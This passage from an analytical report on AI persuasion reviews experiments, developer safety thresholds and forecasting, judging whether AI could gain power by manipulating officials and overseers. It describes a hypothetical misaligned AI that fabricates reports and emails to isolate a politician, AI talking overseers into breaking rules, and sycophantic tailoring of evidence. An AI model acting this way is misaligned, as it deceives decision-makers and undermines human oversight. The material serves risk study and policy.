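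These correlations are based on very few conditions. A standard calculation gives a 95% confidence interval of about −0.5 to 0.5 for the 15 conditions and −0.6 to 0.8 for the eight strategies. The first interval makes a very strong relationship unlikely, but a moderate one is possible in both cases. The strategies also increased signing by similar amounts, from 16.2 to 23.7 percentage points, which makes any relationship harder to detect.

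The correlations also compare conditions rather than individual people. Knowing which model or strategy changed opinions most did not help predict which one produced the most signatures. People whose opinions changed could still have been more likely to sign than people whose opinions stayed the same.

The results for factual information are stronger evidence that the effects on attitudes and on signing have different causes. In both experiments, conditions in which people felt they had learned more also changed attitudes more, with correlations of 0.87 and 0.85. How much people felt they had learned had little correlation with signing (−0.15 and −0.16). Each experiment had only a few conditions, but they were enough to detect a strong relationship with attitudes, and no similar relationship appeared with signing.

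In 2025, telling the AI to give facts about the issue changed support for the petition almost three times as much as other instructions did, but had about the same effect on signing as they did. In 2026, giving facts was among the best of the eight strategies for changing attitudes but the worst for signing. Letting the AI choose among all the other strategies had the largest effect on signing (23.7 points), followed by helping people plan when and how they would act (21.2 points) and leading them through a series of growing commitments (20.6 points).

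One likely reason is that AI changed attitudes mostly among people who did not already support the petition, but increased signing mostly among people who did. Supporters needed a reason to act now, and more facts about a cause they already believed in may not have given them one. The researchers checked whether supporters' attitudes were already too favorable to improve further, and this did not explain the pattern. However, the analysis was exploratory, so the result needs a test planned in advance.

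The request itself may also have mattered more than the arguments. Every strategy began with an instruction to get the participant to sign, while no AI asked the control group to sign. If much of the effect came from a polite and persistent request, all eight strategies would work, with only small differences between them, and this is what the study found. The researchers could test this explanation with an AI that asks people to sign without giving reasons.

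### Attitude scores as a proxy

Attitude scores can overstate the danger. A new model that changes ratings by 15 points may be no better at getting people to act than a previous one that changed them by 10. This is especially likely if the new model improved by making more factual claims, since facts about an issue seem to change people's opinions more than they get people to sign petitions. That improvement might not help a recruiter or an AI trying to corrupt an overseer.

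Attitude measures can also understate the effect on action. In the 2026 study, the strategy with the smallest effect on attitudes moved support for the petition by only 0.02 standard deviations, yet all eight strategies raised signing by at least 16 percentage points. A safety test that measured only attitudes would have rated that strategy as almost harmless. AI's lead over the canvassers was also larger for donations than for opinions. A system that is good at getting sympathisers to act could be more useful to someone seeking power than one that wins over opponents, because a recruiter would approach sympathisers first.

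How much this matters depends on what the person has to do. When evaluators rate an AI's answers, the rating is the action the AI needs, so an attitude test measures that risk fairly directly. Choosing between two candidates is also close to stating an opinion, at least for someone who was going to vote anyway. Getting a supporter to the polling station is more like getting them to sign a petition. Attitude scores are least informative about recruitment and about persuading an overseer to knowingly break a rule, because both depend on what a person will risk after agreeing.

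## Extending the results to decision-makers and long relationships

Ministers and the engineers who oversee AI systems have more expertise than the participants in most persuasion experiments, and may have used the same assistant for longer. Experiments with doctors, military cadets and executives suggest that expertise makes people harder to mislead, though sometimes only slightly. But these experiments tested AI advice, not attempts by AI to persuade, and there is even less evidence on persuasion within long relationships.

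### How much knowledge protects people

In the contest with expert humans, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI's lead was 7.0 points among people who started out knowing less about the issue and 5.4 points among those who knew more. Of the 14 characteristics they tested, only one other, the person's starting opinion, significantly changed AI's lead.

These figures probably compare people at the 25th and 75th percentiles of knowledge, the percentiles the researchers used for starting opinions. If so, and if knowledge follows a bell curve, AI's lead shrinks by about 1.2 points for each additional standard deviation of knowledge. AI would still lead by about 2.6 points with someone three standard deviations above average. This is a long extrapolation, because few online survey participants know an issue as well as the minister responsible for it.

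The result also concerns AI's advantage over human persuaders, not its total effect. Well-informed people may resist every persuader, or a good human may persuade them almost as much as AI does. The election experiments favour the first explanation, since people who were more involved in politics were persuaded less.

### Professionals who receive wrong advice

In most experiments on professionals, an AI gives an answer, which is sometimes wrong, and researchers count how often the professionals follow it. This task is closer to an overseer's job than rating a policy in a persuasion experiment is, because it has a right answer that the professional is supposed to find.

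In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 physicians working in dermatology 16 questions each. The physicians first answered alone. They then saw an AI's answer with the sources it cited, judged whether each source supported it, and could then change their own answers. The AI raised accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. It led physicians to correct 110 wrong answers, but also to abandon 23 right ones.

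A second experiment tested what happens after an AI has earned some trust. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes how Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the product seem credible, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft in a picture was friendly or hostile. They then received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer.

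| People | Advice they received | Share who went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians who had been right | Wrong answer, no cited source seemed to support it | 8% (2 of 25) |
| Physicians who had been right | Wrong answer, a cited source seemed to support it | 65% (15 of 23) |
| Very experienced radiologists | Wrong rating | 55% |
| Inexperienced radiologists | Wrong rating | 80% |
| West Point cadets | Wrong identification by AI | 8% |
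| Members of the public like the cadets | Wrong identification by AI | 18% |

The rows measure slightly different things. The radiologists' figures include mistakes they would have made anyway, since even with correct suggestions they misjudged about a fifth of the mammograms. The figures for the cadets and the public are estimates adjusted for differences such as age and practice scores.

Expertise helped in both comparisons that tested it, but how the advice was presented seems to matter at least as much. The same physicians who almost always rejected an unsupported wrong answer usually accepted one that seemed to have a source. The groups were small, and Chanda and colleagues did not randomly assign the supporting sources, so physicians who were already unsure may have read them more generously. Still, the result fits the persuasion experiments, in which facts and evidence changed more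 minds than other approaches. A dishonest system that cited real but misleading sources might persuade a professional who would reject an unsupported claim.

When people saw the AI's answer may also explain part of the range. The physicians and cadets gave their own answers before seeing the AI's, while the radiologists apparently saw the AI's suggestion as they read the image. If that is why the radiologists did so badly, an AI company could easily protect its reviewers by having them record their own judgment first.

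The cadets' result is encouraging but narrow. They were students, not serving officers, and their task was to identify aircraft rather than weigh an argument. They also took the test in 2025, three years after the public did. Both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5%, compared with 4.6%). That is sensible if the description is true, but people who rely on test results are vulnerable to a system that performs well in tests and badly afterwards.

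Professionals can also be hard to influence when the advice is good. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. Those with access to a language model scored 76%, and those without it scored 74%. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the unaided physicians, so the physicians with access had ignored or failed to get much of the help it could have given. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a more recent trial in real clinics, where researchers compared physicians' notes to see whether a referral chatbot had changed their decisions. The notes of physicians who had its help were almost indistinguishable from those of physicians who did not. Notes are a crude measure, and a few decisions could have changed without affecting them, but the chatbot clearly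 did not take over the physicians' reasoning.

### Executives, judges and the missing experiments

People who run organisations have more power than most doctors, but there is less evidence about them. Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025), in *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, asked nearly 300 managers and executives to forecast Nvidia's share price a month ahead. Half could then consult ChatGPT, and half could talk with one another. The ChatGPT group became more optimistic and confident and their forecasts got worse, while the discussion group became more cautious and their forecasts improved.

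The finding about accuracy is weak because everyone forecast Nvidia's share price over the same month. If the price had soared, the optimists might have been more accurate. The change in confidence doesn't depend on what the share price did, and it is more relevant to persuasion. Someone who wants an executive to approve a risky plan may only need to make the executive more confident in it, whereas talking with colleagues seems to make executives less confident.

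The largest experiment on people who hold state power took place in Pakistan's trial courts. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, randomly assigned 1,559 judges to one of three groups. The first received an AI assistant called JudgeGPT and training in using it, the second received JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law, and the third received only the general course. In a district with a typical share of judges from the first group, courts resolved an estimated 6.3% more cases. Appeals fell slightly, and the judges' written opinions showed little sign of increased religious or gender bias.

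These results are reassuring about an honest assistant, but they don't show that the judges would have resisted a dishonest one, because nobody had told JudgeGPT to favour a side. The judges used it mainly to clarify legal concepts and help with drafting, and their opinions came to contain more AI-written text, so a biased version would have had many chances to influence them. The targeted training quadrupled use of the tool, but more use doesn't always mean more risk, because the training also steered judges towards editing and summarising and away from open-ended legal questions whose answers are harder to check.

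Experiments in which an AI tries to persuade legislators, ministers or the staff of an AI company are hard to find. This is a main gap in the evidence, because the paths to power through decision-makers and overseers depend on influencing these people. Estimates of how easily an AI could persuade them currently rest on studies of doctors reading images and voters discussing policies.

Researchers could narrow the gap without putting a real decision at risk. For example, they could ask civil servants to recommend one of two invented policies, and give half of them an assistant with hidden instructions to favour one. A colleague would then review each recommendation. This would show how often the assistant changed the recommendation and how often an ordinary review caught the assistant's influence.

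### What protects officials and what exposes them

Officials have advisers, lawyers and formal procedures to catch false claims. They also have a reason to check what they are told, because they may lose office over a bad decision.

These protections are much weaker if everyone relies on the same AI. Suppose three people must approve a proposal, and a misleading AI report has a 20% chance of fooling each of them. If they judge independently, all three will be fooled only 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If all three read the same AI summary and miss the same problems because of it, the chance could be close to 20%.

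Officials are also unusually exposed, because someone who needs a single minister can put all their effort into that person, while a campaign has to reach hundreds of thousands of voters. Ministers leave a long public record of speeches, votes and interviews, and their assistants may also hold their private drafts. Personal data added little to persuasion in single conversations with strangers, but those experiments used details such as age and party, which reveal far less than years of correspondence.

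Many officials already give AI the attention that campaigns struggle to get. AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government’s Decisions?* reports that Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, often spends one or two hours a day using chatbots to structure his thoughts. He asks for a few more ideas, thinks about them and prompts again, usually four or five times. An hour and a half a day over 220 working days would total 330 hours a year, as long as about 1,400 of the conversations in the contest with expert humans. But when AlgorithmWatch asked for his prompts, the ministry replied that he had not used chatbots in his role as minister. Official records may therefore miss the kind of use that most affects an official's thinking.

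AlgorithmWatch also tested how chatbots respond to requests an official might make. In one test, a model drafted replies to two German politicians who had asked what the evidence on AI regulation supports. It wrote to the centre-left politician's office that the evidence favoured strong regulation, and to the centre-right politician's office that the evidence favoured caution. AlgorithmWatch attributes the reversal to the change of politician, but the two emails also expressed opposite worries, so the model may simply have matched its answer to the worry in each email. Similar changes made no difference in some other tests.

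This kind of flattery could leave two ministers each believing that the evidence is on their side, though it would not help an outsider change either minister's position. Fact-checking alone would miss such flattery. The government guidance that AlgorithmWatch reviewed tells officials to check AI output but rarely explains how to detect a one-sided summary.

### Using one assistant for months or years

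An assistant that someone has relied on for years might have some of the influence of a trusted friend or doctor, which the strangers in the contest with experts lacked.

People already trust AI advisers after one conversation, but trust alone doesn't seem to change what they do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants decide on a donation after talking with an AI, another person or nobody. Participants rated the AI as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but also as more flattering. Donations did not differ between the three groups. Claude did increase donations in the fundraising experiment, where it was told to raise money. Trust in an adviser may therefore make little difference until someone uses it to push people in a particular direction.

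In an experiment with 1,500 participants and 30 kinds of decision, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found that AI advice on average moved people away from their initial leanings. Most of the experts they surveyed had not predicted this. Making the AI more flattering weakened the effect, but participants did not prefer a more flattering AI, and leading models were not becoming more flattering over time. These results are evidence against Barnes's 2021 scenario, in which people become tied to assistants that echo their opinions.

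AI advice moved people further from their initial leanings if they often used AI in their own lives. Frequent users may be better at learning from good advice, or they may follow AI more readily whether or not it is right, which would make them easier to manipulate. This experiment can't separate the two explanations, because people chose how much to use AI.

The same difficulty affects research on dependence. In 2025, researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI had 981 people use ChatGPT daily for four weeks. Those who used it most tended to be lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it by the end. But loneliness may have led people to use the chatbot more, rather than the other way around. The researchers also did not test whether dependent users were easier to persuade, and an argument about AI systems gaining power would need evidence of that link.

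Kalla's eight-week field experiment did test persuasion over time and found almost no effect, although the chatbot was new to its participants. The radiologists' experiment suggests a stronger influence, since the radiologists followed many wrong suggestions after only ten correct ones. But it had no comparison group that skipped those ten, so it can't show how much the early accuracy contributed to their following the wrong ones.

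Users' attachment to an AI can influence a company even if nobody intends it to. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users who had grown attached to GPT-4o campaigned to get it back, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. The company retired it for good in February 2026.

The campaign delayed the decision by about six months. OpenAI kept the final say and had an ordinary commercial reason to listen to paying customers. This falls far short of an AI gaining power, but it shows that users can influence an AI's overseers in a way that persuasion experiments don't cover. A system that could not persuade the people who decide whether to switch it off might still benefit from millions of users who would complain if it were switched off.

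### Controlling what else a person sees

In the discussion so far, the AI influences its target only through conversation. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that a very capable AI could also shape what the target hears from everyone else. The essay's hypothetical example is a government that uses AI throughout its work, where a misaligned system aims to make a politician stop trusting a longtime adviser.

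The AI tells the politician that the adviser is disloyal. The chief of staff mentions that the adviser has been absent lately. The AI fabricated a think-tank report that criticises the adviser's record. Angry emails arrive, some from constituents and some fake, about an issue the adviser had said to ignore. When the politician asks for the case in the adviser's favour, the AI gives the weakest version. The politician also remembers ignoring the AI's warning about an infrastructure bill and suffering badly for it.

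On this account, the politician gives in without needing a brilliant argument, because the AI has nearly always been right, six other sources seem to agree with it, and checking every claim would take time that rivals are not spending. According to the essay, this should work for surprising but believable claims, but not for absurd ones such as 1 + 1 = 3.

The essay answers three objections, the first of which is that governments will adopt AI too slowly. It argues that adoption is already well under way, citing the Pentagon's plan in January 2026 to put leading models on all its networks. Wildberger's daily use of AI and the experiment in Pakistan's courts also support this.

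The second objection is that people resist beliefs that go against their interests. The essay responds that an AI can present almost any request as good for the target, for instance by telling a politician that it will help them win re-election. That is plausible, but it works better for some requests than others. It is easier to convince a politician that a new policy will be popular than that a trusted friend is a traitor.

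The third objection is that somebody will expose the lie. The essay points out that tobacco executives maintained for years that smoking was safe, despite many attempts to correct them. This is a poor comparison, because the executives profited from the false belief, while a politician gains nothing from losing a loyal adviser. The essay's stronger argument is that an AI that filters a politician's information could keep the correction from reaching them. Corrections worked very well in the conspiracy experiments, but every participant received one.

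Each false item also adds to the risk of discovery. If the AI fabricated six pieces of evidence and each had a 10% chance of exposure, the chance of at least one being exposed would be about 47%. The essay suggests that the politician might dismiss one fake as an ordinary AI mistake. An AI could reduce the risk by selecting true evidence instead of inventing it, but then it could only push claims that had some real support.

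The scenario's biggest weakness is that the AI starts with so much power. It controls most of what a politician reads, and either works throughout the government or cooperates with the other AIs that do. A system in that position could already delay messages, alter documents or bury reports. The scenario is therefore a better account of how an AI could extend or protect its power than of how it would first get it.

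The essay also recommends that governments protect themselves by avoiding large shared memories that would let copies of an AI coordinate, and by placing competing AIs where they can catch one another's lies. The second measure could fail if the AIs collude or if politicians can't tell which one to believe. The executives' experiment suggests regular discussion with colleagues who have not consulted the same AI as another defence.

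### Handing over decisions

An AI can also gain influence without changing anyone's mind, when people delegate decisions to it because it is fast, cheap or good at the task. A persuaded official believes something new but still makes the decision, whereas one who delegates it may have no opinion on the matter.

The Albanian government, for instance, has introduced an "AI minister" called Diella to handle public procurement. AI may also have influenced the tariffs that the Trump administration announced in April 2025. According to AlgorithmWatch, observers worked out the formula behind the tariffs and noticed that several chatbots gave the same formula when people asked how to fix trade deficits. AlgorithmWatch accepts that nobody can prove the administration got it from a chatbot. If it did, AI shaped a major economic decision without trying to persuade anyone, and despite the chatbots' warnings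 that the formula was simplistic and risky.

Persuasion experiments would not detect the influence an AI gains when officials approve its recommendations without reading them. The experiments measure opinions that participants report, and an official who hasn't read a recommendation has formed no opinion about it. A model could do badly on every persuasion test and still end up making many of a government's decisions because its work was usually good.

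Delegating decisions to an AI gives it lasting control only if people can't take those decisions back. A ministry that lets an AI rank bids can return to human ranking next year if it still employs people who can do it. The change becomes harder to reverse once those people have left, or once nobody can reconstruct how the AI reached its decisions. The judges in Pakistan were far from that point, since they used AI for research and drafting and still decided the cases themselves.

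The two routes can reinforce each other. An AI that already prepares a department's decisions also chooses much of the information the staff see, which gives it better opportunities to persuade them to give it more responsibility. But a misaligned AI might not need to argue for this. Years of reliable work would give officials a good reason to trust it with more, and nothing it did in those years would look like manipulation.

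## Turning persuasion results into thresholds and forecasts

When trust builds up over years, people have no obvious moment to object, so AI companies and regulators try to decide in advance which test results should make them act. Most of their thresholds for manipulation are still vague, and one of the main tests has become too easy for the newest models. The results that attract the most attention, such as AI's win over champion debaters, should barely change forecasters' estimates of whether AI could gain power through manipulation.

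### What companies and regulators track

A good threshold specifies what to measure, what to compare it with, what level triggers a response and what the response is. For example, a company could promise extra monitoring for any model whose success rate at getting office workers to break a confidentiality rule is at least 10 percentage points higher than a skilled human's. People could disagree about whether 10 points is the right level, but they would know when a model had reached it.

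OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published much less specific thresholds. Both companies, like Anthropic, have a voluntary policy on severe risks from AI. OpenAI and Anthropic also have separate documents on how they comply with California law and with the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to help show that they meet their duties under the AI Act.

| Document | Does it cover manipulation? | Threshold |
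|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (2025) | No, dropped in April 2025 | None |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (legal compliance) | Yes | None so far |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 (April 2026) | Yes, labelled exploratory | Severe harm from changing beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes contexts |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 (July 2026) | Not as a separate risk | None |
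| Anthropic, Frontier Compliance Framework (December 2025, legal compliance) | Yes | Numbered tiers of capability |
| EU code of practice (July 2025) | Yes, one of four risks that signatories must assess | Each developer sets its own tiers |

OpenAI tracked persuasion as a major risk in the first version of its Preparedness Framework, from 2023, alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. A model reached the "medium" level if it was as persuasive as typical human writing, such as a newspaper opinion piece. "High" meant as persuasive as a national campaign to get voters to the polls, and "critical" meant able to convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. Most later experiments have not tested whether AI can persuade people to take such actions.

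OpenAI dropped persuasion as a tracked category in April 2025. Under *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. OpenAI said that persuasion did not meet these criteria and that many of its dangers needed solutions "at a systemic or societal level". Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, was unconvinced, objecting that the danger may not stay as ordinary and reversible as it is today.

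The evidence on fading persuasion effects and on covert persuasion mostly supports OpenAI's argument about mass opinion. The argument is much weaker for an overseer or an official, who may make an irreversible decision before the effect fades.

Dropping a category also means that no test result in that category can trigger a response. In August 2026, OpenAI's tests of an upcoming model, Astra, suggested a large advance in hacking. OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out the critical level, and announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A persuasion result could not start the same process, because the framework no longer has a critical level for persuasion.

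OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* does cover influence operations, election interference and other campaigns to manipulate public opinion. But OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of harm only for the framework's other three risks. It says that its approach to manipulation is still exploratory and that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

This seems to fall short of the EU code, which calls for measurable tiers for all four risks, including at least one tier that the developer's model has not reached. The code also defines manipulation more broadly, covering the targeting of "high-stakes decision-makers" as well as large populations, while OpenAI's definition focuses on public opinion and democratic processes.

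**Google DeepMind** added manipulation to its framework in September 2025, five months after OpenAI removed it from its own. Under the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts, and if this would reasonably lead to more severe harm than people could expect without generative AI. This is a better threshold than a score on an attitude scale because it requires a change in behaviour and a link to serious harm. However, the framework gives no numbers for "substantially" or "severe", so two careful reviewers could disagree about whether the same data show that a model has crossed the threshold.

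The threshold also covers only misuse by people. For models with their own aims, Google DeepMind instead looks at stealth and at how well a model understands its situation. A model that openly persuaded its overseers to give it more access might score low on stealth and still be dangerous.

Google DeepMind could still release a model that crosses the threshold, because it may decide that the added risk is low if other public models are just as capable and have weaker safeguards. That is reasonable for one company, since holding back a model achieves little if people can use an equally dangerous one. But if every developer reasons this way, the least careful company effectively sets the standard for all of them.

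Google DeepMind also argues that the risk of manipulation doesn't justify very costly protection against model theft, because manipulation does harm more slowly than other misuse and society can defend itself. The experiments with warnings and corrections support the claim about defense for mass opinion, but less so for a single official who never hears the correction. The argument makes little practical difference, because Google DeepMind's framework recommends the same level of security for manipulation as for cyberattacks, chemical weapons and biological weapons.

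**Anthropic** considered adding persuasion to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025). In a footnote, it recognised the potential risks of highly persuasive models but said it did not yet understand the capability well enough to include it. None of the four thresholds in the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers persuasion. They concern two levels of help with chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research.

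Manipulation matters indirectly to the last two thresholds. To show that a widely used model is safe, a developer may need evidence that it does not tend to manipulate users. Once AI does much of the research behind a safety assessment, the policy also calls for careful analysis of whether AI systems have manipulated the evidence. The policy addresses manipulation of trainers and overseers more directly than any other company policy in the table, but it does not specify how much manipulation would be too much.

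Anthropic's legal compliance document partly fills this gap. Anthropic says the document covers harmful manipulation and sorts models into tiers by capability. So OpenAI and Anthropic both name manipulation as a risk in the documents they wrote for regulators, but neither sets a threshold for it in its voluntary policies.

### What the developers' own tests have found

The companies test different things. Google DeepMind uses the method of Akbulut and colleagues, which compares conversation with one-sided reading (Google DeepMind, 2026). According to its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), Gemini 3 Pro was more effective than the material without AI but not significantly more effective than earlier models. It did not reach the alert threshold, which is set below the main threshold to give early warning.

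Comparing each new model with the one before it can miss a gradual increase in persuasive effect. Suppose each model adds 2 points and the test can detect only differences of 3 points or more. After five models the effect would be 10 points larger, although no model tested as significantly more persuasive than the one before it. A fixed alert threshold would catch this increase, but Google DeepMind allows itself to move that threshold if it judges that the model is still far from the main threshold.

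Anthropic tests whether a model can run an influence campaign from start to finish. The summary *Agentic Influence Campaigns* describes tests of Claude Mythos Preview on two scenarios. The model did better than its predecessors but still needed a lot of human direction. It could not independently manage networks of fake personas, coordinate the delivery of content or deceive people at scale. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that a version of a later model, Claude Opus 5, without safeguards was well below the level of concern.

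By September, however, a version of Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 without safeguards had scored in the range that Anthropic associates with Tier 2, its threshold for harmful manipulation (Anthropic, *System Card*, 2026). Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the targets were simulated rather than human and the test appeared saturated, meaning that scores were so near the maximum that it could no longer distinguish a capable model from a very capable one.

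Both reasons are sound, especially since simulated voters don't scroll past a message as real voters can. But companies still have to decide what to do when a result is inconclusive. Google DeepMind's rule is to apply safeguards when it can't rule out that a model has reached a threshold. A similar rule for manipulation would give companies a reason to build a harder test before the old one saturates.

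Monitoring after release provides another indicator. Anthropic (2026) reports disrupting misuse of Claude in seven areas, including influence operations and fraud, between December 2025 and August 2026. Only one of the cases involved its most capable class of models. Such reports show what people attempt with models, but not how many people those attempts persuaded.

### Has Altman's forecast come true?

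In October 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, predicted on X that AI would be "capable of superhuman persuasion" well before its general intelligence exceeded that of humans. He added that the results could be very strange. Whether he was right depends mostly on what counts as superhuman persuasion.

| Possible meaning | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Changes strangers' stated views more than champion debaters do in text chat | Achieved |
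| Does so when limited to human speed and message length | Not achieved, AI and debaters tied |
| Raises more in small donations than professional fundraisers do | Achieved |
| Influences people more than a trusted friend or a charismatic leader does | Not tested |
| Gets more people to act against their serious interests than skilled humans do | Not tested |
| Changes a national vote more than a good human campaign does | No evidence of it |

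On the first definition, persuasion came first. Anthropic judged in September 2026 that even Mythos 5.1 remained well below the capability of the company's own researchers and engineers, so AI was not yet superhuman in general intelligence. But the forecast has no dates, so if AI reaches that level in 2027, people could argue about whether a lead of about a year counts as "well before".

Altman also wrote "capable of", so the lack of visible effects on elections doesn't refute the forecast. The strange outcomes he mentioned would require people to use the capability successfully, and the evidence for that is much weaker.

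The AI Impacts survey *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) asked AI researchers how much concern various scenarios deserved over the next 30 years. 79% answered "substantial" or "extreme" for the manipulation of large-scale public opinion trends. This measures concern, not probability, since a person can be very concerned about an event they consider unlikely. The scenario also covers only mass opinion.

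Barnes's 2021 estimates of 15% and 30% are more useful in this respect because they attach a probability to a described capability. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about getting people to act against their own interests concerns a more important outcome, but has no deadline or agreed test. A forecasting question needs an outcome that matters, a test, a deadline and a probability.

### How far a result should move a forecast

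A test result is evidence for a claim only if the result is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, expresses this in odds:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the result if the claim is true ÷ chance of the result if it is false)

Suppose a forecaster is estimating the probability that a manipulation route to power exists, meaning that by 2035 an AI system, or people using one, could gain lasting control of an important institution mainly through manipulation. All the numbers here are invented. The forecaster starts at 5%, or odds of 5 to 95. If the route exists, the probability that AI beats human debaters is 95%. It is still 85% if no such route exists, because AI can write hundreds of words in a second.

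The win multiplies the odds by 0.95 ÷ 0.85, or about 1.12, and the forecast rises from 5% to 5.6%.

A more informative experiment would look for a result that is unlikely if the route doesn't exist. Suppose an AI with a hidden aim gets many experienced staff to break a serious rule, even though they were warned and a colleague reviews their decisions. This result might have a 50% chance if the route exists and a 5% chance if it doesn't, so observing it would multiply the odds that the route exists by ten.

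| Result | Chance if the route exists | Chance if it doesn't | A forecast of 5% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI beats champion debaters | 95% | 85% | 5.6% |
| AI loses to them | 5% | 15% | 1.7% |
| AI gets staff to break a serious rule | 50% | 5% | 34% |
| AI fails to do so | 50% | 95% | 2.7% |

Debating contests are better at ruling out the danger that an AI could manipulate its way into power than at establishing it. An AI that can't out-argue a person in a chat is less likely to be able to gain power through manipulation, but one that can may still lack everything else it would need. Current models beat the debaters, so these contests can no longer rule them out.

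The main disagreement is about the 85% chance of AI winning if no route existed. Someone who thinks that winning debates and manipulating officials depend on the same underlying skill would expect AI to do badly at both in that case. If they put the chance of a win at 30%, the same result would raise their forecast from 5% to 14%. AI's lead in the contest depended on fast writing, which is a reason to choose a number higher than 30%.

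Repeated results can also inflate a forecast. Ten studies of text conversations with paid strangers share most of their weaknesses, so the tenth adds much less evidence than the first. Multiplying the odds by 1.12 for every study would raise a 5% forecast to about 14%, which is more than the evidence supports. An experiment with a new audience or a more demanding action would add more evidence than another large survey.

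### A better forecasting question

"Will AI out-persuade experts in a study?" is a weak question. The answer has been yes since June 2026, and it would have been yes whether or not AI could help anyone gain power. A stronger version could ask:

*By the end of 2028, will researchers publish a randomised experiment, with an analysis plan registered in advance, in which an AI with a hidden aim gets at least 10 percentage points more people to take a harmful action than a skilled human persuader with the same aim does?* The experiment would have to meet these conditions:

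- **Audience:** at least 200 people in each group, all of whom approve or check similar decisions in their jobs.
- **Payment:** participants can end the conversation at any time without losing money.
- **Opposition:** they know that someone may try to mislead them, and they can consult a colleague who has not talked with the persuader.
- **Cost of action:** the action breaks a rule that they understand, and it puts at least a day's pay at risk.
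- **Delay:** they must confirm the action two weeks after their last contact with the persuader.

With about 200 people in each group, the study would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting the difference if a human persuader succeeds with 10% of people and the AI with 20%. Researchers could protect participants by using an invented office task and returning any lost pay afterwards.

The known studies do much better on the weak question than on the strong one.

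| Study and result | Weak question | Conditions of the strong question that it met |
|---|---|---|
| Champion debaters: AI changed more views | Yes | Delay, since a small lead lasted for months |
| Professional fundraisers: AI raised more | Yes | None |
| r/changemyview: AI earned more deltas than typical users | Arguably | Payment, and opposition in part |
| Eight weeks of covert persuasion: almost no effect | No human persuader | Payment in part, since nothing forced users onto the topic |
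| Petitions: AI got more people to sign | No human persuader | None |
| Debt collection: older AI did worse than humans | No | Payment and cost of action |
| Pakistani judges: an honest assistant raised output | Not about persuasion | Audience |

None of these studies meets more than two of the five conditions. The one that combined unpaid listeners with a costly action found that AI did worse, but that AI is now badly outdated. The strong question is therefore open, and a forecaster can't answer it by extending the trend in attitude scores.

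A strict question can also resolve as "no" because nobody runs the experiment. If a forecaster sees a 30% chance that researchers run it in time and a 20% chance that AI then succeeds, the probability of "yes" is 6%. Someone who read the 6% as the chance that AI has the ability would be too reassured. It is better to publish the two estimates separately, or to ask only whether AI would succeed if researchers ran the experiment.

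No single question covers all four paths. A question about mass opinion should be about voters instead of staff, in a campaign that randomises whom it contacts. A question about recruitment should be about how many people in 10,000 agree to something dangerous.

### False alarms and missed dangers

A threshold that is too easy to reach restricts useful systems. An AI that helps people quit smoking or give up a conspiracy theory has to be persuasive, and a limit based only on attitude change would not distinguish it from an AI that spreads propaganda. False alarms can also outnumber real ones when dangerous models are rare. Suppose that 2 of 100 models are dangerous, and that a test catches 90% of dangerous models but also flags 20% of harmless ones. The test would flag about 21 models, and fewer than 2 of them would be dangerous.

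A stricter test might flag only 2% of the harmless models but miss one of the two dangerous ones. About a third of its alarms would then be real. The better choice depends on what happens after an alarm. A sensitive test makes sense if an alarm only triggers a closer look, which is how Google DeepMind uses its alert thresholds, but a decision to withhold a model needs stronger evidence.

Refusals can make a dangerous model look safe. In Anthropic's test of Mythos Preview, the fully trained model refused both scenarios from the start and completed almost none of the tasks. This is good evidence of what an ordinary user could get from the model with an ordinary request, but not of what someone could get by removing or bypassing the safeguards. Anthropic also tests a version without safeguards to measure that.

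A model's willingness to persuade people on harmful topics needs a separate test from its ability to do so. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) measured whether models attempt such persuasion, regardless of whether they succeed. Many of the models were often willing, and attacks designed to bypass safeguards could make them more willing. Akbulut and colleagues found that how often a model used manipulative tactics did not reliably predict how well it persuaded people, so a low score on one measure doesn't establish a low score on the other. Their results also differed between countries, so a model tested only on Americans or Britons might be more dangerous elsewhere.

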